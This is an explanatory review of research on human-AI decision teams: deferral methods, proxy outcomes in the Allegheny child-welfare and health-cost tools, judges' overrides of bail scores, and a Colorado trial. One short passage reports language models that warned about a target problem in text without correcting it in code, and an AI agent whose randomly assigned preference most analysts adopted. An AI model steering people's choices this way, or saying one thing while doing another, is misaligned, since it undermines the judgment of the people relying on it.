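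The specialising is clear in the cancer data. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. The ordinary model was wrong on 29% of that group, whereas the model trained for the team made no mistakes there, but it made more mistakes on a group of slides that pathologists almost always got right. The data set had only 127 slides, so the result for the difficult group rests on about 13 of them. The team's total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking a pathologist) fell by only 2%.

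The gains also shrank as the models became more capable. In the galaxy task, one form of joint training cut the total loss by an average of 39% for the simplest model and 9% for larger ones. In the cancer task, the average reduction fell from 4.5% for the simplest model to almost nothing for the larger one. The larger model's reduction rose to 1.7% when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, because avoiding some errors again meant making others. Builders with a powerful model and plenty of data may gain little from this kind of training, at least where the person and the model see the same information.

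### When the person has the last word

In Allegheny County the software can't take a call away from a screener. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied an arrangement closer to this, in which the person sees every recommendation and either accepts it or works the case out alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and working the case out costs λ points of effort. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, accepting is the better choice when the model's confidence is at least

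a − λ/(1 + β)

For a screener who is right 90% of the time, with β = 1 and λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. Raising the model's accuracy from 55% to 75% on its doubtful cases would not change the screener's decisions, because the screener would still ignore those recommendations. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to be right, and confident, in cases where the user would accept the advice.

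On data the researchers constructed to illustrate the idea, a simple model trained this way was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, but it raised the team's average score from 0.593 to 0.654. They then tested two types of model on four real data sets, which covered loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The points the team actually earned fell in all eight tests.

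The problem was that the training measure rewarded confidence as well as right decisions. With β = 1, an accepted recommendation counted for 2p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A right answer given at 76% confidence counted for 0.52, and the same answer at 99% counted for 0.98, although the decision was identical. Training could therefore improve the measure without producing more right decisions.

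On the credit-risk data, training produced a model that was never confident, so users would always ignore it. The team's actual score fell from 0.575 to 0.500, the same score users would have had with no tool. The constructed example shows that the most accurate model doesn't always produce the best team score, but these results don't give builders a reliable way to find a better model. Bansal and colleagues also assumed that users follow the threshold perfectly, and they didn't test the model with real users.

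### The team's score depends on the recorded outcome

All these methods need a right answer to score the team against, and in practice they use the recorded outcome. If removal is a poor measure of risk to a child, a team trained to predict removals has the same fault as an outcome model.

It may even be worse, because the method also uses the outcome to judge the person. Screeners investigated 80 of the family A calls, and 2 led to a removal. Scored against removals, the screeners were wrong 78 times, while a model that always predicts "no removal" would be wrong twice. The handover rule would therefore take these calls away from the screeners, even though only they were considering whether the children were hungry.

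The Allegheny test supports this. De-Arteaga and colleagues included the method of Madras and colleagues, which was about as good as the combined model at finding removals but significantly worse at finding substantiated cases and families offered services. They point out that this was to be expected, since the method is designed to predict only the recorded outcome.

A team can also be more unfair than either of its members. Mozannar and Sontag simulated moderators of offensive tweets and measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model and 3 for the simulated person. When the software chose which cases to hand to the person by comparing its confidence with the person's, the team's gap was 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

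### The training data must include the person

Learning to defer requires cases with both the person's decision and the right answer. Researchers can pay people to label more photographs. They can also collect decisions for a small sample and train a second model to predict where the person would go wrong on the rest, as Mozannar and Sontag did. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, reasoning that people tend to make similar mistakes.

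None of this solves the hotline's problem of selective labels. Every case with a recorded outcome has the same decision, D = 1, so the data can't show when screeners are right to close a call. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' first hospital simulation, the method of Madras and colleagues scored 0.767 when every outcome was visible, but its score fell to 0.584 when only the outcomes of patients prioritised by the experts were. The combined model's score fell only from 0.858 to 0.846.

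*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) brings deferral closer to such settings. Its software learns from past actions and the rewards that followed, and sends each new case either to the person or to an algorithm that chooses an action. The paper also considers records in which people always took the same action in certain cases, which is the difficulty with family C.

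Much of the evidence also comes from simulated decision-makers. Madras and colleagues used real data on reoffending and on patients' health, but they trained another model to stand in for the human. They gave it one extra piece of information, which for reoffending was whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime. In one experiment, they then reversed 30% of the simulated person's answers about younger defendants. This made the simulated person less accurate overall than the tool, but the best teams of the two still did better than either alone, because the tool handed over mainly older defendants. The result shows that the method can find a weakness of that kind, but real judges' mistakes may be much harder to identify.

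### People may not stay the same

A deferral rule learned from last year's decisions assumes that people are just as accurate this year, and at every hour of the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a model could correctly clear 77%, the software should leave those cases to the radiologists in the early morning and use the model by late morning.

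Mou and colleagues add the person's recent record to the handover rule, so the software relies less on the person after a run of mistakes. This method did better than ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hateful messages, again with simulated experts. It also requires feedback fairly soon on whether the person was right, but a hotline has to wait up to two years to learn whether a child was removed.

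Other recent work relaxes different assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers teams whose available experts change over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers experts who have limited time. The basic rule ignores that limit, so if a screener is slightly better than the software at everything, it sends the screener every call. In the paper, the penalty for handing over a case depends on how busy the experts are, and the software learns from feedback that arrives late and only for the cases it handed over.

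When software defers cases to people, it may change how well they decide. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) argues that deferral can leave people with a long run of cases that mostly have the same answer. Someone who rarely sees the other answer may start to miss it. People may also make the opposite mistake, as students do on multiple-choice exams when they keep getting the same answer, begin to doubt themselves and change correct answers. In either case, the software divided the work based on the person's past accuracy, which no longer applies.

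*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes leaving every decision with the person and having the software choose only what information to show. That suits child protection and the courts, where a human official decides each case, better than deferral does. A county could show the score for families with long records and hide it when the screener is likely to do better without it. The software's builders would still need to predict how screeners respond to a score in order to know when to hide it.

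## Does the recorded outcome match what users are deciding?

The case for outcome models, and for most methods of training for the team, depends on how well the recorded outcome matches the goal of the decision. If the match is poor, a model's accuracy is weak evidence that its advice is good.

### Five causes of target mismatch

Guerdan and colleagues describe five ways in which a label can come to differ from what the user wants to know.

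**Measurement error** means that the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the outcome users care about. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but they record arrests, and police arrest some people more often than others for the same offenses.

How much harm this does depends on its pattern. Let a be the chance that a case with Y* = 1 gets the label Y = 1, and b the chance that a case with Y* = 0 gets it. Then

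P(Y = 1 | X) = b + (a − b)·P(Y* = 1 | X)

If a and b are the same for every kind of case, and a is larger than b, the model's probabilities are wrong but its ranking is right. Suppose that 50% of children in families like A are at risk, and 40% in families like B. If the county removed a quarter of the at-risk children, whatever their record, and no others, the removal rates would be 12.5% and 10%, and family A would correctly rank first. But the county may help most families like A in other ways and remove only 5% of their at-risk children, while removing 75% of those in families like B. The rates are then 2.5% and 30%, as in the invented example at the start, and family B wrongly ranks first.

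**Intervention effects** arise because the decision changes the outcome. The decision can also move the recorded outcome and the goal in opposite directions. For example, enrolling patients in a treatment programme may raise their medical costs while improving their health, so anyone who used cost to measure illness would conclude that the programme made people sicker.

**Selective labels**, the problem with jailed defendants and with family C, leave the outcome blank for people who got the other decision.

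**Selection bias** means that more outcomes are missing for some groups than for others. If judges seldom release people from a certain group, the model has few examples of them and predicts their outcomes less accurately.

**Confounding** occurs when facts missing from the record influence both the decision and the outcome, as when screeners act on something alarming that a caller said.

Of the five problems, measurement error can affect any task, while the other four matter mainly where the decision changes the outcome or determines whether anyone sees it. When people guess how many jellybeans are in a jar, their guesses don't change the number, and the experimenter knows it for every jar. At a hotline, all five problems can occur at once. Private information also causes more trouble there. Information the model lacks can improve a screener's decisions, just as it can help someone estimating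 house prices, but the screener's information has already shaped the records the model learned from.

Most experiments on how people use predictions avoid these difficulties. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 such studies, most published between 2018 and 2022. In 66, the researchers treated the label as the goal, gave the person and the model the same facts, and assumed that the decision had no effect on the outcome. Of the other six, two examined private information, one measurement error, one selection bias, and two aims that the label leaves out. None tested what happens when decisions change outcomes, or when several problems occur together. So if people in an experiment make better use of a model's advice about jellybeans, that is weak evidence that hotline staff would do the same.

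Having AI build the model may not avoid the problem either. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models to write code that predicts what would happen to people without an intervention, such as what would happen to a child if a county screened out a call about them. Training on all past cases would repeat the mistake in the tutoring example. If the records are complete enough, one remedy is to train only on people who didn't get the intervention.

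Without a hint in the prompt, none of the first six models corrected for this in the child-welfare or health-care tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. With full instructions, the share rose to 99–100%. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models warned about the problem in the text but did not correct for it in the code. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

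### Health costs as a proxy for health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The study had unusually good data for studying measurement error. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

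The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To see how this affected access, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

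The tool predicted patients' medical costs for the next year, and race was not among its inputs. It passed the usual test, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not have closed this gap.

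All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may still struggle with transport or time off work, and that discrimination and distrust may reduce the care that Black patients receive. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

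| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected by predicted illness accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than those selected by predicted cost, but almost as much of the avoidable spending that such programmes can hope to reduce.

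The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to change the target to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Chance could easily explain that difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

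This is strong evidence that a model can predict its target well and still mislead its users. But it supports choosing a better outcome to predict, not returning to predicting expert decisions, because a model that imitated these enrolment decisions would have learned much the same bias. The new target is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so counting diagnoses may understate how ill they are. The hospital's approach also assumes that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, which the study did not test.

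### What Allegheny's screeners were trying to decide

The health-cost researchers could compare the proxy with medical records. At the Allegheny hotline, the best evidence of a mismatch comes from the tool's users.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours over two visits observing and interviewing workers at the hotline. They watched nine screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions with it. The workers explained their thinking as they went. They then interviewed all nine screeners and four supervisors.

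The workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the tool predicts the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. One supervisor described high scores for 15- and 16-year-olds whose only reported problem was missing school. The scores reflected the family's other records, but truancy did not put these teenagers at high risk. A screener pointed out that the chance of removal "is inherently going to be increased by our involvement", because only the county can remove a child.

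Some workers rejected screening calls by long-term risk. Others were willing to consider it but didn't know how to weigh a two-year forecast against the current allegation. One screener said the tool should have no role. Yet all four supervisors and four of the screeners used the score when they were unsure. One of them thought it could counteract personal bias, for instance when a report of a dirty house might reflect a difference in values more than a danger.

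Workers' accounts of the tool's influence weren't always reliable. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, then, while a researcher watched, changed one from "screen out" to "screen in" because the score was high.

The county saw the mismatch differently. In 2018, a deputy director complained that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation instead of the child's risk a year or two later, and said that getting them to trust the score would take time. The tool's designers had deliberately chosen a longer horizon to complement the screeners' short one. If the hotline should consider both immediate and long-term risk, the difference between the score and the screener's judgment is useful. If its job is to respond to present danger, the tool predicts the wrong thing. Interviews with 13 people can't settle which is right, but they show that the county and many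 of its workers had different goals. Kawakami and colleagues add that grading workers on how well they predict removals tests them on a task they aren't performing.

A similar difference appeared in Washington State, where caseworkers filled in a risk form during investigations. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares the forms with the same workers' written notes. The form's designers meant it to assess the chance of future abuse, but caseworkers concentrated on whether abuse was happening at the time. In 31.5% of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, caseworkers had marked "no risk" for that item on the form. The comparison can't show whether the form or the notes were right, but it suggests that a model trained on the forms would miss much of what the workers knew.

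### How to test a proxy

The easiest test needs no data. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "oracle test", a thought experiment from an earlier paper on the Allegheny tool. Users imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. If the proxy is removal, they would still worry about the hungry children in family A.

This question also helps to interpret disagreements between experts and a tool. If a screener wants to visit a family with a low score, a supervisor could ask, "If you knew that the child would not be removed, would you still send someone?" If the answer is yes, the disagreement is about the target. If it's no, the screener probably has information about the chance of removal that the tool lacks, or either the screener or the tool has misjudged that chance. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose their targets,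 describes a similar practice. Some of them looked for cases that a label seemed to misclassify and relied on experts in the field to judge whether it had.

An agency that records several outcomes can train a model on one and test it on the others, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with substantiated cases and services. The test is more convincing if the other outcome comes from outside the agency. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) linked the Allegheny model's scores to hospital records and compared children in the highest-scoring 5% with those in the lowest-scoring half. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, 2.0 per 1,000 of the high-risk children had injuries associated with abuse, as did 0.2 per 1,000 of the low-risk children. The scores were not linked to cancer, which suggests that the model wasn't just identifying children who were ill or often in hospital. Mathematica's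 *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* likewise reports that the scores of a child-protection model in San Diego were unrelated to medical visits for reasons other than maltreatment.

A tenfold difference is good evidence that predicted removal is related to danger. But the safest half contains ten times as many children as the riskiest 5%, so at these rates the two groups would have about the same number of abuse injuries. The comparison also leaves out the middle of the scale, where Kawakami and colleagues found that workers had the most trouble using the score. And injuries are weak evidence about neglect, which is the allegation in most discretionary calls.

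Researchers can also test whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) compares how well a score predicts acceptable proxies with how well it predicts an unacceptable one, such as race. The method converts the score into a separate probability for each proxy. It then ranks each person's prediction errors across the proxies and tests whether the error for the unacceptable proxy tends to be the largest.

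Coston applied this to a model that used test scores and college grades to predict which law students would have above-median grades in their first year. The model passed the test for gender. But for 91% of people, it predicted race better than it predicted first-year grades, final grades or passing the bar exam.

The 91% is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. In these data, 93% of people are white, so giving everyone a 93% chance of being white produces a small error for nearly all of them, even if the score contains no information about race. The AUC is better evidence because a model can't raise it by predicting the larger group for everyone. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome the model was trained to predict. Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive and as a reason to re-examine the choice of target. A pass would also be limited evidence,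 because a score could predict arrests much better than it predicts race even if arrests were a poor measure of crime.

### What nobody can test

All these checks compare one record with another. Developers can check a proxy directly if someone eventually records the goal itself. *proxymate* (2026), a set of methods that its developers tried on six applications at Meta, compares a proxy with the main outcome. A county can't do this for "whether this child is at risk" because it has no record of that outcome.

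In the formula for measurement error, b is zero if the county removes only children who are at risk. The removal rate is then a·P(Y* = 1 | X), and the data reveal only this product. A removal rate of 2.5% could mean that half of the children are at risk and the county removes 5% of them, or that 5% are at risk and the county removes half of them. More data would make the 2.5% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

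Using several proxies helps if their errors have unrelated causes. Guerdan and colleagues mention latent class analysis, which estimates a hidden category, such as having a disease, from several imperfect signs. The method assumes that the signs' errors are independent once the true category is known. In Allegheny County, the same investigation can affect whether the county substantiates an allegation, offers services and asks a court to remove the child. If the investigator misses a danger, all three records may be wrong.

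Analysts can instead work out how large a mismatch would have to be to change their conclusion. Suppose the removal rate is 2.5% for families like A and 30% for families like B, and b is still zero. Family A's children are then at greater risk only if the county is more than 12 times as likely to remove a child at risk from a family like B as from one like A. People who know the county can judge whether a difference that large is plausible, but the data can't confirm their judgment.

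No measurement can settle what the goal should be. Managers and screeners could agree on every fact about a child and still disagree about whether the hotline should act on a danger that may be two years away.

### The reply that removal is narrow and severe

The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) include the objection that the tool just predicts the child-welfare system's decisions. Defenders can reply that removal depends less on one worker's habits than other outcomes do, because it also requires a court order.

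The county also had evidence for dropping the score that predicted new reports and keeping the one that predicted removal. The 2019 methodology report by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that screeners were less likely to consider calls with high new-report scores suitable for investigation. A check against children's injuries also suggested that the new-report scores added nothing to the removal scores.

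Predicting a severe outcome mainly keeps b low, because a court is unlikely to remove a child who is safe. Removal would be a less reliable sign of danger if courts sometimes mistook poverty for neglect. But a severe outcome doesn't make a, the chance that a child in danger is removed, high or equal for every kind of family. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. A high score means that courts often removed children from families with similar records, so many of those children were probably in danger. A low score means that courts seldom did, but the children may have been safe or the county may have dealt with the danger in another way.

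So removal is a better basis for the tool's "screen in" recommendations than for its "screen out" ones. Children with low scores have a low rate of abuse injuries, which gives some support for screening out, but not for families whose problem is neglect.

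## Do experts help or harm when they overrule the tool?

Some disagreements between a screener and the tool are about the goal. In others, the screener has information the tool lacks that changes the chance of a removal, so the override should be more accurate than the tool's prediction. Whether it is depends on how often experts have such information and how well they use it.

### The broken leg

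In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example that researchers still use. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for a formula to learn their effect from past evenings, but anyone can see that this one will probably keep him at home.

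Meehl accepted that people should overrule a formula in such cases, but he thought the cases were rare and that experts would find too many of them. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers in 100 cases. It is wrong in all five that involve a broken leg and right in 76 of the other 95. An expert has information about the broken legs that the formula lacks, and correctly overrules it in those five cases. But the expert also overrules it in 15 ordinary cases, and the formula was right in 12 of those. The expert corrects eight answers and spoils 12, so the number of right answers falls from 76 to 72.

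### A test for private information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposes a test of whether experts know anything that a tool does not. The test compares cases with the same recorded facts, which no algorithm working from those facts could tell apart. If an expert's judgements still predict the outcomes of these cases, the expert must be using information that isn't in the recorded facts.

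A doctor might see pairs of patients with matching records and, in each pair, admit one patient and send the other home. Suppose that in 40 of these pairs, exactly one patient turned out to need treatment. A doctor with no information beyond the records would admit the right patient in about 20 of them. If the doctor did so in 28, luck is an unlikely explanation, because 40 coin tosses give 28 or more heads less than 1% of the time. The full test works similarly. A computer repeatedly swaps the expert's judgements within randomly chosen pairs and counts how often the swapped judgements fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones. If few records match exactly, researchers have to pair similar ones, and the small differences between them may explain part of the result.

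Alur and colleagues applied the test to hospital admissions for bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score did not include, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. So an expert who passes the test should not necessarily make the final decision.

A failed test is ambiguous if the recorded outcome is a proxy. Screeners whose decisions didn't predict removals might have no private information, or they might be using private information to find children who are hungry rather than children who will be removed. At a hotline, even a passed test would mean little, because the county removes children only after investigating. Decisions to investigate would therefore predict removals even if screeners chose at random.

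### Judges who overrule a risk score

The New York bail simulation assumed that judges would follow the software in every case. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies real decisions by judges who saw two risk scores and a recommendation but could ignore them. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

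Some of these overrides may reflect leniency rather than poor prediction of risk. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 80 of every 100 defendants, and a judge prefers to release 90. The judge will overrule at least 10 recommendations even if he or she ranks the defendants by risk exactly as the tool does, and more of the released defendants will probably get into trouble.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. For the lenient judge, the rule would also release 90. If the judge had only gone further down the tool's list, both would release the same people and have the same rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again). Any difference between the two rates must come from the judge ranking defendants differently than the tool does.

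The rule would release some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges, who get similar defendants within the same shift. Among defendants with scores below a given cutoff, one judge might release 80% and another nearly all. For each judge, they plotted the defendants' misconduct rate against the share released, then extended the line to 100% to estimate what would happen if everyone below the cutoff went free. At low cutoffs, some judges already release almost everyone, so the line doesn't have to extend far.

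They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the rule. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, although the margin of error is wide. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people judges released and an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. If both figures are exact, the people judges jailed were safer than those they released. But the second figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the two groups may have been equally risky.

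The more cautious test showed that at least 20% of New York's judges made mistakes. That test gave judges the benefit of the doubt about private information, whereas Angelova and colleagues counted such information in their favor only if it lowered misconduct.

The other 10% of judges did better than the rule, so some people can improve on a score. A judge's results in the first half of the data predicted their results in the second half, which suggests that the differences aren't just luck. But these better judges would be hard to pick out in advance, because they overrode the tool about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics. The one clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

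To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. Both models would have produced nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly above the tool's, so the two groups weighed the recorded facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the tool's. Their usual way of weighing the tool's inputs explained only 0.7 points of that gap, and most of the rest came from departing from it in particular cases.

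Some of these departures had identifiable causes. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much. They also paid less attention to warnings from court staff, which did predict misconduct. After hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges did not react. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

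Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, Angelova and colleagues call a judge high-skill if the estimated chance that the judge is worse than the tool is below 90%. The high-skill judges as a group still had a misconduct rate 1.5 points lower than the tool's.

The proxy problem is smaller here than at a hotline, because the law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. But a judge who knowingly took a risk to keep a parent at home would still count as mistaken. The comparison also can't show whether these judges would have decided better or worse without the scores.

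### Changing the advice but not the prediction

An override may depend more on blame than on information. Judges in Kentucky already received a predicted risk for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for those at low or moderate risk, without changing the predictions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50% for defendants close to the cutoff.

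The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant committed a violent crime, a judge who had followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature behind it. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, the number of overrides in a court is a poor measure of how much private information its judges have, because it also depends on how much blame they risk by overriding.

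Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

After Allegheny County introduced its tool in 2016, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the correct counts, so the tool missed part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova first analysed the episode in 2020. Their follow-up with more robust methods, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

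Screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, so they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. In particular, they tended to catch families whose risk the tool had underestimated. When a wrong score meant they needed a supervisor's approval to close the call, they were slightly too ready to follow it, which fits Albright's point about the consequences of disagreeing.

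This is good evidence that screeners do not follow scores blindly. It is weaker evidence that they have private information, because they could look up many of the same records. A screener who sees eight earlier reports beside a low score can tell that something is wrong without learning anything from the caller. Many of the errors were also small. The standard of comparison was the corrected score, so the study shows that screeners resisted faulty predictions. It does not show that children were safer as a result.

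Fogliato and colleagues describe a similar accident in Maryland, where court staff miscalculated some recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges gave more lenient sentences when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

### Overrides and racial gaps

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened in the Allegheny tool's first two years if the county had followed the scores automatically, which it has never done. The investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher under the screeners' actual decisions. In interviews, screeners said they looked at each family's whole situation and made allowances for what the tool left out.

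A smaller gap does not prove that the overrides were good, because screeners who ignored the tool and tossed coins would have produced no gap. The overrides would be clearly beneficial if the children whose calls screeners closed were safe, but comparing investigation rates can't show whether those children were safe.

Checking the overrides against the outcomes the tool was trained to predict doesn't settle whether they helped or harmed, either. The tool predicted those outcomes better than the workers did, but Cheng and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the workers were pursuing different outcomes.

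Researchers also disagree about whether introducing the tool changed racial gaps. Fogliato and colleagues found no effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who include two of the tool's designers, found that it narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided several of these problems with a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five workers discuss each report and decide whether to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams could see a removal-risk score like Allegheny's for about half of the households, chosen at random. The score was based on the family's past records but not the current allegation. Teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

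Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which the workers didn't see and the tool didn't predict. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, though the evidence for that effect is weaker (p = 0.068). The share of children with extremely high harm fell by 60%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

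The trial detected no change in removals, partly because it was too small to detect even a large one. An evaluation that measured only removals, the event the tool predicts, would have found no benefit.

The workers did not achieve this by following the scores. With or without the tool, they investigated about 30% of reports, and children with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as children with low ones. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn an earlier draft's finding that workers with the tool investigated fewer high-risk families and more low-risk ones. That finding came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where workers didn't use the tool.

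With the tool, teams chose different children to investigate at a given level of risk. Among children whose reports the teams closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score (p < 0.1). Since nobody investigated these children in either group, the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe. Among children who were investigated, investigators found injuries in about 11% when teams had the tool and 6% when they did not.

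One possible explanation comes from the teams' notes. When workers could see the score, they wrote more about who had custody and what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from piecing together the family's history, which left them more attention for the call. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

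The best evidence about overrides concerns children with the highest score, 20, whose reports the teams closed. When teams had not seen the score, these children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had seen it and still closed the report, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference). Workers who knowingly overruled a very high score usually seem to have had a good reason. Forcing them to investigate every such family would have required many more visits and probably prevented little harm.

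Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured this rule. For instance, they assumed that children whom workers had investigated despite scores below the top 30% would have been no worse off without a visit. Workers with the tool still did slightly better than the rule under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under the rule, the county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own.

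The trial is stronger evidence for giving workers the score than for any claim that they outperform it. The follow-up was short, and much neglect does not lead to a hospital visit. The tool seemed to remove a large racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children, but only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in that comparison had just over 20 children.

### What workers say when they disagree with a score

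*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of team discussions recorded during a trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. The transcripts cover 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. Scores and decisions were not significantly associated across the reports, and the researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a child's cuts, which might have come from scratching or from abuse.

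Workers found mid-range scores useless. One said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means." They never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, but when a score didn't match, they usually looked for a flaw in the tool and kept their decision.

Some of their reasons were based on relevant information that the tool lacked. In one case, they thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight. In others, social workers were already visiting the family. But some reasons were wrong guesses about how the tool worked. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records. Both kinds of reason can lead to the same override, so a count of overrides can't show how many were based on mistaken beliefs about the tool.

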